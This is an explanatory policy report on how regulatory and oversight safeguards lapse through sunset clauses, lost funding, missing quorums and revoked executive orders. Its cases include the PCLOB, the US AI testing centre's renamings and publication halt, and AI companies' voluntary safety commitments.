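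Three private citizens, two state agencies and an academic organisation sent objections that the NRC judged serious. Some pointed out that one of the newer regulations covers how operators respond to a fire or explosion, while the aircraft rule requires engineers to consider the danger when they design the plant. The commission withdrew the expiry date in January 2026, then restored it in April. The aircraft rule will now end on 8 April 2027 unless the commission extends it.

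In its reply, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *The Sunset Rule* (2026) acknowledged that some designers would no longer have to consider a deliberate aircraft crash, and that some plants could change their aircraft protections under the agency's ordinary process for approving changes. But it said the requirement had never been necessary to meet the legal standard of "adequate protection", and that stronger airport security and cockpit doors had made such an attack less likely.

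The commission's argument about cost weakened between the two documents. In December 2025 it said the added safety would not justify the cost. By April it said only that it was "not clear" that the added safety did. An agency with doubts about a permanent rule can leave the rule in place while looking for better evidence. Once the rule has an expiry date, the same doubts can end it, because its supporters have to persuade the agency to act.

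### Useless rules and undefended ones

Reformers are right that useless rules remain in force when rules are permanent by default. One of the NRC's procedures for reviewing reactor sites was last used in the 1970s, and two of its hearing procedures had never been used. FERC still had rules for provisions that Congress had repealed. Both agencies could have removed these rules years earlier, but nobody had a strong reason to do the work. The Department of Energy argues that this is why a promise to review old rules isn't enough.

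These examples are weaker evidence that useless rules do much harm, because a hearing procedure that nobody has ever used costs companies almost nothing. Idaho offers better evidence for the reformers, since Little's administration found about a fifth of the chapters unnecessary and most people who commented wanted it to go further. But counting chapters or restrictions doesn't measure how much money anyone saved.

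The deadline also made officials review the EU law they had, and Britain might never have compiled such a large inventory of it without the threat of expiry. But a government can set a deadline without that threat, by requiring officials to publish a list of rules for repeal by a fixed date and leaving unlisted rules in force. Britain ended up doing something close to this, although it had threatened mass expiry first. A deadline without the threat might produce a shorter list, since officials would lose nothing by leaving a useless rule off it.

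An expiring rule survives only if someone knows it exists, has time to defend it before the deadline, and can either renew it or persuade whoever has the power to. Idaho had a complete rulebook and a governor willing to reissue most of it. British officials were still finding laws seven months before those laws were due to expire. The US health department knew which regulations it had, but later concluded that it had underestimated the work of reviewing them.

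Setting many rules to expire at once attracts attention. Idaho's agencies held more than 40 public meetings about their rules, and opponents from many industries fought the British bill. A single rule with its own expiry date can lapse with much less public attention. Only six submissions objected to the aircraft rule's expiry date, although the rule concerns a possible attack on a nuclear plant. An expiring duty to test AI models for a rare danger could have just as few defenders, especially if the danger had never caused an accident.

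## How can an oversight body stop working while its law stays in force?

An oversight body can become dormant without Congress repealing its statute if it lacks money, a quorum, a head or permission to publish its findings. Bodies not created by statute, such as the Cyber Safety Review Board and the US AI testing centre, are even easier to stop.

### No money

Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) in 1972 to explain new technologies to its members. By 1995 the office had about 140 permanent staff and an annual budget of about $22 million, around 1% of spending on the legislative branch. It had published about 750 reports on subjects such as acid rain, lie detectors and missile defence. A board of six senators and six representatives, split equally between the parties, oversaw its work.

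Republicans won both chambers of Congress in 1994 and wanted to cut Congress's own budget first. They argued that the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) duplicated the work of other research bodies, and that its studies were so slow that Congress sometimes voted before they arrived. Some conservatives also thought the office was biased, partly because it had doubted in the 1980s that President Reagan's planned missile shield would work. Its defenders replied that a study cost very little compared with the programmes it examined. The House voted to keep a smaller office, but the final spending bill paid only for closing it, and OTA shut in September 1995.

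Congress did not repeal the 1972 Act, so OTA needs only an appropriation to reopen. Its supporters have never won one large enough to restart it. Representative Rush Holt, a physicist, tried several times. In 2018 the House rejected a $2.5 million amendment by 217 votes to 195. The next year the House Appropriations Committee approved $6 million, but the final spending law left it out. Since 1995, supporters have had to win a new budget line rather than defend an existing one.

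GAO, the congressional auditor, took over part of OTA's work. It began making technology assessments in 2002, and in 2019 it set up a science and technology team whose subjects have included AI. A review for Congress that year recommended strengthening GAO and the Congressional Research Service instead of reopening OTA. Congress has regained much of the expertise, but it went seven years without any replacement and no longer has the bipartisan board that gave legislators a direct stake in the studies.

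### No quorum

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board has repeatedly lost its quorum. Congress created it in 2004 inside the president's office, with members who served at the president's pleasure. *Trump's Sacking of PCLOB Members Threatens Data Privacy* (Nojeim and Lorenzo Perez, 2025) reports that Congress rebuilt the board as an independent agency in 2007. Members then needed Senate confirmation and served six-year terms, and no more than three of the five could belong to the president's party. Congress deleted the provision that members served at the president's pleasure, but did not say when a president could remove them.

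The reform meant to strengthen the board left it empty for five years because two presidents and the Senate took that long to choose and confirm new members.

| Period without a quorum | Length | How it began |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 to August 2012 | About five years | Congress rebuilt the board and its seats needed filling |
| January 2017 to October 2018 | About 20 months | Members left before successors arrived |
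| Summer 2021 to February 2022 | Roughly seven months | Members left before successors arrived |
| January 2025 to at least early December 2026 | More than 22 months | President Trump removed three members |

Together these gaps cover nearly half the time since 2007. Only the last one required a president to remove anybody.

The board was effective when it had enough members. After Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013, it examined the government's bulk collection of Americans' phone records and found no case in which the programme had prevented an attack. Congress banned that kind of collection in 2015. The board's chairman at the time said its early investigations also led the government to declassify more than 100 facts. When the board has too few members, staff can continue existing projects, but the board cannot open an investigation or issue a report of its own.

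On 21 January 2025, a White House personnel official emailed two of the Democratic members, Travis LeBlanc and Edward Felten, and gave them two days to resign. They refused, and the president removed them and the third Democrat, Sharon Bradford Franklin. One Republican seat was already vacant because the Senate had not acted on a nomination President Biden made in June 2024. The removals left one member, the Republican Beth Williams.

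LeBlanc and Felten sued, arguing in their complaint that the removals would "starve Congress of the information it needs to legislate" (quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *LeBlanc v. United States Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board*). On 21 May 2025 Judge Reggie Walton ruled for them, finding that because the board was designed to be independent, its members had implied protection against removal without cause. On 1 July an appeals court suspended the ruling. It thought the government would probably win, because the president can normally remove officers of this rank at will unless a statute clearly protects them. The court then put the case on hold until the Supreme Court had decided a similar one.

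The Supreme Court decided that case, *Trump v. Slaughter*, on 29 June 2026. It held that presidents have unlimited authority to fire members of independent agencies, as Law360's *High Court Strikes Down Presidential Firing Limits* reported. The ruling overturned a 1935 precedent. The same day, the court protected governors of the Federal Reserve, the central bank, from such firings. Masnick (2026), in *humphrey's executor*, called this exception unprincipled.

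The privacy board's case was apparently still open in mid-November, when James (2026), in *Court Should Protect Independence of Privacy and Civil Liberties Watchdog*, urged the appeals court to side with the fired members. The members can still argue that their board only studies and advises, while the Federal Trade Commission, the agency in *Slaughter*, enforces laws. But a victory would come too late to restore the quorum. Felten could have stayed only until 29 January 2026, and Franklin did not sue. LeBlanc's term runs until 2028, so he and Williams would make two members, one short of the three required.

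### Reports from a board of one

In October 2024, while it still had a quorum, the board adopted rules for operating without one. A spokesperson told Nextgov that these rules allow it to keep producing "professional staff reports". The agency's employees produce these reports without a board vote.

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's reports on Section 702 changed focus after it lost all but one of its members. In 2023, its three Democrats recommended requiring a court to approve searches for Americans' messages, while its two Republicans, including Beth Williams, disagreed. By April 2026, only Williams remained, and a new staff report raised the concern that the FBI might be searching for Americans too rarely and so missing threats. Jake Laperruque of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, called it "a BethCLOB report", combining Williams's first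 name with the board's initials, PCLOB.

A full board might also have judged the programme more favourably by 2026. Congress had tightened the rules two years earlier, and the FBI's recorded searches for Americans had fallen from more than 57,000 in 2023 to 7,413 in 2025. However, Goitein (2026) told Congress in January that the FBI had not tracked all its searches, so the true number could be much higher.

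Staff without a full board can still criticise the government. According to PCLOB's *Events and Press*, another 2026 staff report found that the FBI's method for ranking domestic terrorism threats lacked rigour and did little to direct its resources. But the same page lists an opinion article by Williams urging Congress to renew Section 702. Because she has no colleagues on the board to write a dissent, readers of a staff report on Section 702 have little way to judge how much her views shaped it.

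The October 2024 rules kept some useful work going, but they may also make the board look more functional than it is. When the European Commission agreed in 2023 to let personal data flow more freely to American companies, it relied partly on the board to check US surveillance. In July 2026 Williams met the responsible European commissioner to discuss the board's "continuing role" in that arrangement. If the law creating the board had been repealed, the Commission would have had to decide what to do without the board.

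### Did the expiry date do more than the board?

Section 702 was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Congress extended it to 12 June, then let it lapse. Companies must still obey the orders that keep collection going, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) explains. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* cites the Brennan Center's calculation that collection can continue until 17 March 2027.

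After that, the government would generally need a separate court order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target was a foreign power or its agent. It had an estimated 349,823 targets under Section 702 in 2025, so it could not realistically continue at that scale. On 6 June the Republican chairs of two Senate committees asked the administration to prepare, if necessary, an executive order authorising surveillance to fill the gap. If a president can lawfully do that, the expiry of a power restrains the government less than one would expect from the statute.

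The law's expiry date prompted far more public argument in 2026 than the board did. It led lawmakers to introduce competing bills, one to extend the law unchanged and another to require a warrant for searches about Americans. In November, more than 25 civil society groups wrote to oppose renewing the law through the defence bill. Baratta reported that Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who supports the programme, wanted to renew it before the new Congress arrived because he expected "a very different 702" afterwards. The board's main contribution was a staff report that critics rejected. A president can disable a board by removing its members, but needs Congress to change an expiry date.

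The board's members have access to secret files, which an expiry date does not give anyone. In April the two senior members of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked the government to publish, within 15 days, the court order under which surveillance was continuing. The government had not done so by early December. Before the 2024 renewal, by contrast, Congress had the board's detailed 2023 report.

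Renewal does not always bring more restraint. Goitein argues that the 2024 law, which limited the FBI's searches, also greatly expanded the range of businesses the government could compel to help with surveillance. In 2026 the expiry date led to more scrutiny than the permanent board did, largely because the board was barely functioning. The 2024 renewal suggests that an expiry date and a permanent board work better together.

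### Counting the undecided cases

The effect of a missing quorum is easier to measure at a body that decides cases. The Merit Systems Protection Board hears appeals from federal employees, including whistleblowers, who say the government wrongly fired or punished them. It needs two of its three members to decide a case, and it lacked that quorum from January 2017 to March 2022. Its judges kept issuing initial rulings, but anyone who asked the board to review one had to wait.

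By the end of the period without a quorum, 3,793 cases were waiting, an average of about 61 for each month. For the first two years the only member, Mark Robbins, kept studying cases and recording his votes in case a colleague arrived. None did, and when his term ended in early 2019 his votes no longer counted. The board then had no members for three years. The new members took most of the next three years to clear the backlog, so some employees waited far longer than the board went without a quorum.

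The Federal Election Commission, which enforces the rules on money in American elections, lost its quorum in April 2025, after President Trump had fired one Democrat and two Republicans had resigned. The commission has six seats and needs four members to hold a meeting or approve enforcement. A third Republican left later that year, and the two remaining Democrats could not penalise anyone during the 2026 midterms. CBS News' *Weeks before Election Day, the nation's campaign finance regulator can't enforce* (2026) described the election cycle as projected to be the most expensive on record.

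*Trump's FEC Nominees Will Finally Get a Senate Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reports that Trump nominated two Republicans to the Federal Election Commission in February 2026, but a Senate committee did not send them to the full Senate until 1 December. The Senate was due to vote on their confirmation on the evening of 7 December. Confirming them would restore the quorum, but the commission would have only four members, and all four would have to agree to open an investigation. The commission often split along party lines even when it had more members.

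By then more than 300 enforcement matters were waiting. *FEC on the Cusp of Regaining Quorum as Senate Prepares to Vote* (Greenwood, 2026) reported that nearly a third were approaching the five-year limit for seeking civil penalties. Delay could therefore mean that nobody ever pays a penalty in roughly 100 cases. A late decision can still help a wrongly fired employee, but an AI oversight body would probably face the election commission's problem more often, because a warning about a dangerous model does little good once the developer has released it and millions of people are using it.

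### No head

In July 2026, President Trump removed every member of the Election Assistance Commission, a two-party body that helps states run elections (Blacksberg, 2026, *What is the Election Assistance Commission With No Commissioners?*). Its staff could continue their daily work. But decisions on voting technology and standards could suffer (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Trump empties out election commission leadership just months before midterms*).

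Staff can usually keep applying old standards after the leaders have gone, but someone has to approve new ones. A year's delay may do little harm with voting machines, which change slowly, but AI models change so quickly that a laboratory still using last year's tests could miss the most important risks, even if it were fully staffed.

A hostile leader can do more damage to an oversight body than a vacancy, because when the post is empty, career staff can continue the work they already have authority to do. In February 2025 Russell Vought, the acting director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices lenders, told its employees to stop nearly all their work. The bureau still had a statute, staff and someone in charge.

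### No permission to publish

A body can also finish its work but be unable to report it. The original privacy board sent a draft of its first annual report to the White House, where lawyers made more than 200 changes, by the American Civil Liberties Union's count. They removed a passage about the board's need for the president to make agencies cooperate with it. Lanny Davis, a Democratic member, resigned in protest, and the episode helped persuade Congress to make the board independent.

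Delay can also keep an oversight body from doing its work. The British Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee sent its report on Russian interference to Boris Johnson, the prime minister, in October 2019. The committee could not publish until he had confirmed that the text would not harm national security. He had not done so when Parliament dissolved for the December election, so people voted without seeing the report. The dissolution also ended the committee's membership. Johnson cleared the report just after the election, but the committee had no members to publish it until the following July.

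Some control over publication is reasonable because AI testers may see a company's trade secrets or learn how to make a model help with a biological weapon, and they should not publish either. But the government or company that checks a report for secrets may also be embarrassed by it. A rule that lets the reviewer remove specific passages but requires publication of the rest by a fixed date would make it harder to suppress the whole report.

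### Who has to answer for it?

The case for letting presidents choose who serves is that voters can hold presidents responsible. If a president cannot remove officials who run an agency badly, voters have nobody to punish. A president might also reasonably doubt advice from a predecessor's appointees. Congress has a similar defence when it declines to fund a body. The Constitution gives it control of spending, and a Congress that had to fund every office its predecessors created could never change its priorities. Elected legislators publicly chose to close the Office of Technology Assessment, their own advisory body.

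These are good arguments for allowing presidents and legislators to stop a body's work, but not for keeping its law in place as if the work were continuing. To repeal the privacy board's statute, members of Congress would have to vote on the record, and the president would have to sign the bill. The removals of 2025 required neither a bill nor a public reason, though voters could at least identify the president who made the decision. Responsibility for the earlier gaps is much harder to assign, because George W. Bush, Barack Obama and the Senate all had some part in leaving the seats empty between 2007 and 2012, and each could blame the others.

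Dormancy is easier to reverse than repeal. The privacy board recovered three times without a new law, though OTA has been closed for 31 years. The Senate's new Democratic majority could quickly confirm new members to the privacy board, but only if President Trump nominates them.

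## How long do safeguards created by presidents and agencies last?

President Biden's executive order on AI lasted just under fifteen months. President Trump revoked it on his first day, in an order that cancelled 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda. An executive order stays in force by default, but a president can end it with one signature, and revoking orders in bulk takes even less effort per order.

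Presidents also rely on measures that expire unless somebody renews them. Such a measure can last for decades if one person can renew it easily and wants to keep it.

### Renewal by signature

Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice continuing it. President Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, ten days after students seized the American embassy in Tehran. The hostages came home in January 1981, but every president since has renewed the emergency, usually explaining in a short notice that relations with Iran have not returned to normal. By November 2024 presidents had renewed it 45 times. If renewal had a 97% chance each year, 45 renewals in a row would happen only about a quarter of the time, so the yearly chance of renewal was probably very close to 100%.

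The habit of renewing emergencies can also preserve a safeguard, as it did with export controls. The Export Administration Act, which let the government restrict foreign sales of sensitive technology, expired in August 2001 because Congress had not agreed on a replacement. Three days before the lapse, President George W. Bush declared an emergency and used its powers to keep the existing controls in force. He and his successors renewed that emergency every August. Congress did not pass a new export control law until 2018, this time without an end date. The Commerce Department issued its 2022 controls on advanced AI chips under that law.

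Commerce officials complained that emergency law gave them weaker penalties and police powers than the expired act. Relying on it also reduced the pressure on Congress to act, because exporters still had to follow the rules. But the export controls never lapsed, while the chemical plant rules, which only Congress could renew, ended in one afternoon.

Advisory committees come up for renewal every two years, and presidents renew many of their own with a single order every other September. This routine depends on the president's willingness to continue the committees. In June 2019, President Trump told agencies to close at least a third of the committees that no law required.

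In the Iran and export control cases, the president had to renew measures that extended presidential powers, and presidents rarely give up a power to avoid signing a notice. A safeguard that restrains the president, or companies the president wants to help, would also need the president's signature, but the president would have a reason to withhold it.

### How emergencies became harder for Congress to end

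Congress could originally end an emergency by a majority vote in each chamber, and the president could not veto the decision. The Supreme Court eliminated this option in 1983 in *INS v. Chadha*, which held that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a measure through both chambers and sending it to the president. The case arose after an immigration judge allowed Jagdish Chadha, a former student who had overstayed his visa, to remain in the country, and the House of Representatives voted on its own to reverse that decision.

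Congress rewrote the emergencies law in 1985 to match the ruling. A resolution to end an emergency now goes to the president, who can veto it. With full attendance, ending an emergency against the president's wishes used to take 269 legislators, a bare majority of each chamber, and now takes 357, two-thirds of each.

The difference mattered in 2019, when President Trump declared an emergency to pay for a wall on the Mexican border. The House voted 245 to 182 to end the emergency, and the Senate agreed by 59 to 41. Trump vetoed the resolution, and the House fell 38 votes short of overriding him. Under the original law, the two chambers' votes would have ended the emergency in March 2019, assuming members had voted the same way when their votes were decisive. Instead, it lasted until President Biden ended it on his first day in office, in January 2021. Trump declared a new one on the first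 day of his second term.

*Chadha* made it harder for Congress, but not the president, to end an emergency measure. An AI safeguard built on emergency powers could survive being opposed by majorities in both chambers, then lapse because a new president did not sign a notice continuing the emergency.

### What became of Biden's AI order

Biden's order gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks, and revoking it did not undo the work they had already finished. Three days after taking office, President Trump signed a separate order telling officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy. Whether each part of that work survived therefore depended on further decisions.

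| Part | Where it stood in January 2025 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from developers of the largest models | Commerce had proposed a permanent reporting rule but not made it final | Ended |
| AI Safety and Security Board at the Department of Homeland Security | Had members and had published one set of guidelines | Ended |
| Screening of orders for synthetic DNA | Published, and due to apply to federally funded buyers from April 2025 | Stalled |
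| Rules for agencies' own use of AI | In force through a White House budget office memo | Survived in revised form |
| Shared computing for AI researchers | Running as a pilot | Survived |
| AI Safety Institute | Had staff and testing agreements with two companies | Survived under a new name |

Developers had been reporting under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president make demands of industry for national defence. Companies had to report on models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and share the results of their safety tests. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring these reports every quarter. If the department had finished the rule, revoking Biden's order would not have removed it. Officials would have had to propose a repeal, take public comments and give reasons that a court could uphold.

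Even a finished rule might not have lasted. Congress can cancel a recent regulation by simple majority, without a filibuster, if the president agrees, and in early 2025 it could cancel rules from as far back as the previous August. Biden's officials would have needed to finish a rule within about nine months of the order to protect it from this kind of repeal.

The homeland security board was easier to end. Its 22 members, who included the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, served at the department's invitation. On 20 January 2025 the acting secretary dismissed the members of all the department's advisory committees in one memo, without having to argue that this particular board was useless. The stated reason was to avoid the misuse of resources.

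The DNA screening framework stalled even though the new administration supported the idea. The framework would have required federally funded laboratories to buy synthetic DNA only from companies that check whether a customer has ordered part of a dangerous virus. In May 2025, President Trump ordered his science office to revise or replace it within 90 days, with stronger enforcement. The order meant that someone had to redo a finished document, and the deadline passed in August without a replacement.

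The parts that survived had other support. Laws from 2020 and 2022 already required the budget office to guide agencies' use of AI, so Trump's officials replaced Biden's memo instead of just withdrawing it. The computing pilot gives universities something they want, and Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported that a House committee voted 29 to 0 in June 2026 to put it into law. The AI Safety Institute was part of NIST, and the new commerce secretary found a use for it. The only one of the six parts that placed a direct duty on AI developers is gone. The order was very large, though, and a different six parts might show a different pattern.

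### The board that investigated hacks

The memo that removed all the AI board's members also ended the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major hacks much as air accident investigators examine crashes. President Biden had created it by executive order, using the power Congress gave the homeland security department in 2002 to set up advisory committees. Its members came from government and private companies, and it could only make recommendations.

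The board had shown that it could embarrass a powerful company. Brookings' *Why dismantling the PCLOB and CSRB threatens privacy and national security* (2025) describes the board's report on a 2023 intrusion in which hackers linked to China read senior American officials' email and downloaded about 60,000 messages from the State Department. The board blamed "a cascade of security failures at Microsoft" and concluded that the company could have prevented the attack. Microsoft's president accepted responsibility for every issue the board raised.

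The dismissals ended the cyber board's investigation of Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group that had broken into American telephone companies. Brookings contrasts this with the collision of an army helicopter and an airliner near Washington that same month, and argues that the public would not have tolerated a president shutting down the crash inquiry. The National Transportation Safety Board, which ran that inquiry, also has its own statute. The cyber board had neither a statute nor visible wreckage, so the comparison can't show which of the two gave the transportation board more protection.

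### Do bodies created by order die younger?

In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman listed 175 organisations that existed inside federal departments in 1923 and found that 148 of them, or 85%, still existed in 1973, a loss of about 0.3% a year. But comparing two dates misses every organisation that opened and closed in between, and many on the 1923 list had already survived their riskiest years.

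David Lewis avoided this problem in *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) by following agencies from their creation. Of the agencies the United States created between 1946 and 1997, 62% had ended by 1997. If new agencies appeared at an even pace and faced a constant risk of ending, between 4% and 5% ended each year, more than ten times Kaufman's rate. Lewis found that political turnover was one of the main causes. Agencies were more likely to end when opponents of their creators came to power.

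In *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), William Howell and Lewis studied 425 agencies created between 1946 and 1995. The agencies that presidents and their officials set up without Congress had significantly less insulation from presidential control, such as fixed terms for members or a required balance of parties. In a 2004 article, Lewis found that insulated agencies last longer. Together, these findings suggest that agencies created by order tend not to last as long as those created by statute.

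Some of that difference probably comes from the kinds of bodies presidents create by order, rather than from the legal instrument. Presidents use orders for jobs they expect to be short and for bodies that Congress would not agree to create. Putting such a body into law would not necessarily make it last as long as one that Congress wanted from the start.

Statutory programmes also end. In *After Enactment* (2010), Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell tracked every federal domestic programme established between 1971 and 2003, and found that a programme was more likely to end when the partisan make-up of Congress differed from that of the Congress that created it. An AI safeguard passed with votes from both parties should therefore be safer than an identical one passed on a party line.

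These studies count organisations that exist, whether or not they do their jobs. Kaufman treated an organisation as the same one even if its name or functions changed, so by his definition the US AI testing centre has survived.

### Three names in three years

The Commerce Department set up the AI Safety Institute at President Biden's direction in November 2023. Its job was to develop tests for advanced AI models and run them on models that companies volunteered. OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with it in 2024. No law established the institute, so the department could close or reshape it without asking Congress.

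In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. NIST (2025) described the centre as the AI industry's "primary point of contact" in the government. Testing continued, and in May 2026 the centre announced agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Two earlier agreements had been renegotiated and were still running, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). By autumn the centre had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses the president's preferred term for AI.

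CAISI's leadership was less stable than its work. In April 2026 the department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the White House removed him four days into the job, partly because of its hostility to Anthropic. Mitchell's (2026) *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* instead reports that Burns was still completing the hiring process when the department picked someone else. Either way, no statute set out who could choose a director or on what grounds.

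His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, the head of NIST, became acting director. He still held both jobs on 8 November, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News.

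The administration also told the centre to stop publishing its evaluations. Gizmodo, relaying a Wall Street Journal report, names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of the officials who gave the instruction. At about the same time, on 2 June, President Trump signed an order on advanced AI that told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' hacking abilities. Some officials thought the order had assigned a new group to do work the centre was already doing.

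Besides test results that could help attackers, the halt covered work whose publication the administration's allies valued. On 30 June, Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to ask them to let the centre publish again where possible. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) cites the centre's findings on security flaws in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had helped American businesses avoid them. The centre had not resumed publishing by November.

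The classified process is no easier for outsiders to follow. Officials finished a framework for voluntary reviews of new models by the order's 1 August deadline, but Semafor reported that the White House would not comment on whether it planned to release the text. Companies not invited to the briefing could have trouble deciding whether to take part in the reviews.

### The British comparison

The UK's AI Security Institute also began in 2023 without an act of Parliament and has no direct regulatory powers. Its legal footing is therefore much like the American centre's, but it has far more money and staff. ABC News puts the American centre's allocation at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer puts it at about $15 million for 2026, because it includes half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, and says the British institute has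 almost six times as much. These comparisons imply a British budget of $80 million to $90 million. The British institute also has more than three times as many staff.

Transformer notes that OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety documents for their GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none from the American centre. The documents show only the work that was publicly credited, and the American centre may have reported problems privately. But the two bodies have had very different years despite similarly weak legal protection, which suggests that a government's wish to use its testers matters more in the short run than a statute, though the statute matters when that wish changes.

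### Closer to the White House

In October the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Six months earlier, Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre. Former officials told the Associated Press in November that the centre's staff had been asked to report to a White House office informally.

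Critics of the arrangement fear that political staff could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. An informal reporting line makes this harder to detect, because there may be no written instruction for Congress to request. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) had argued in June that the administration's agency cuts and openness to outside interests undermined trust in its oversight of AI.

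Supporters think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The centre had little influence when it was further away, which strengthens their case. When the government restricted exports of Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the centre appears to have tested them only days before they went offline, and Transformer found that its evaluations had little effect on the decision. The president's chief of staff, the Treasury secretary and several business leaders had more influence.

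An oversight body can also be close to political leaders and remain independent. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and companies still publish the weaknesses her colleagues find. The American centre gained access to the White House after losing permission to publish, so outsiders cannot check whether its advice changes before it arrives there. The halt in publication is therefore more serious than the centre's new access to the White House.

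The wider structure around the centre is just as easy to change. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the president's new coordinating body for AI has no statutory authority. The next president could dissolve it or revive the centre.

### A bill with an end date

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee voted 29 to 0 for the AI Security and Innovation Act, which would put the centre into law. The centre would stay inside NIST and be renamed the Center for AI Security and Innovation, its fourth name. Jay Obernolte, the Republican sponsor, thought the bill's $20 million a year was too little. Roll Call reports that he proposed $100 million but withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew the right figure. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

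The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), which Obernolte brought to the committee, also contains a sunset clause. The section creating the centre would expire five years after enactment, although it authorises money for six fiscal years. Congress would then have to act to keep the centre open, whereas now it continues unless an official decides otherwise.

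This is probably still a good trade for the centre's supporters. If the bill became law in 2027, the centre would be established in statute by the time the next president takes office in January 2029, and Lewis's findings suggest that agencies are most at risk when power changes hands. If Congress let the section lapse in 2032, a commerce secretary who wanted a testing centre could presumably create one the way Biden's did. That would restore roughly today's arrangement, which is weak but better than nothing.

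The bill would do less to address the problems of 2026. The commerce secretary would have to appoint a director within three months, but the text does not limit the secretary's power to remove the director. The director "may" publish evaluations but would not have to. This leaves the choice to the director instead of the White House, though a director whom the secretary can dismiss may not feel free to decide. Companies would still submit their models voluntarily, and no government could use the information they supplied to regulate them. The centre would have no power to make or enforce rules.

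One provision does address the centre's lack of influence. It would require the White House to include the director in any interagency process on AI policy, and it would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council. Under such a rule, officials could still have ignored the centre's tests of Mythos and Fable, but they could not lawfully have excluded its director from the process.

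Senators from both parties introduced their own bill to put the centre into law in February 2026, MeriTalk reported. Any bill that Congress has not passed when its term ends on 3 January 2027 will expire, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. An earlier version of the Senate bill cleared its committee in 2024 but expired at the end of that Congress.

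## How long do AI companies' voluntary commitments last?

An AI company's published commitment lasts until the company changes it, which it can do without anyone else's consent. Outsiders who want to hold the company to the commitment must notice the change and judge whether it weakens the commitment or only rewords it.

### The promises of 2023

Seven AI companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight commitments to the Biden White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test models for dangerous abilities, to share information about risks with governments and one another, and to protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the company's safeguards.

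The companies said they intended to keep these commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force. The commitments therefore had an end point but no end date, and it is unclear who would decide whether, for example, a state law on part of the subject was enough to end them. Until then they would continue by default, and nobody undid them when President Trump revoked Biden's AI order, as Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*

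Wang and colleagues also checked whether the companies were keeping their commitments. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies, counting only evidence the companies themselves had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, or about 16 of the 30 indicators. OpenAI had the highest score, 83%, and Apple the lowest, 13%.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average score was 17% and eleven scored zero. This commitment had three indicators, so the average implies that the other five companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI) together earned about eight of their fifteen possible points.

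A zero means that Wang and colleagues found too little public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Only one of the eight commitments required public reporting, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security measures secret. Some signatories also do little model development, so the promise about model weights hardly applied to them. A high score doesn't show that a promise had any effect, since the company might have done the same things without it. The scores all describe a single date, so they can't show whether the companies' efforts were growing or fading. Regular reports to the White House would have helped, but the White House had set up no way to monitor the commitments.

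### Anthropic's promise to pause

One company's promises are easier to follow over time. Anthropic published its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 19 September 2023. It defined AI Safety Levels, with stricter safeguards for more capable models. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

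Anthropic has replaced the policy eight times since then. The dates and changes below come from the company's version history and the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

| Version | Took effect | Lasted | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | 13 months | Original policy, with the promise to pause |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | 5½ months | More flexible safeguards; up to six months between rounds of tests instead of three |
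| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | 6 weeks | New thresholds; end of a promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
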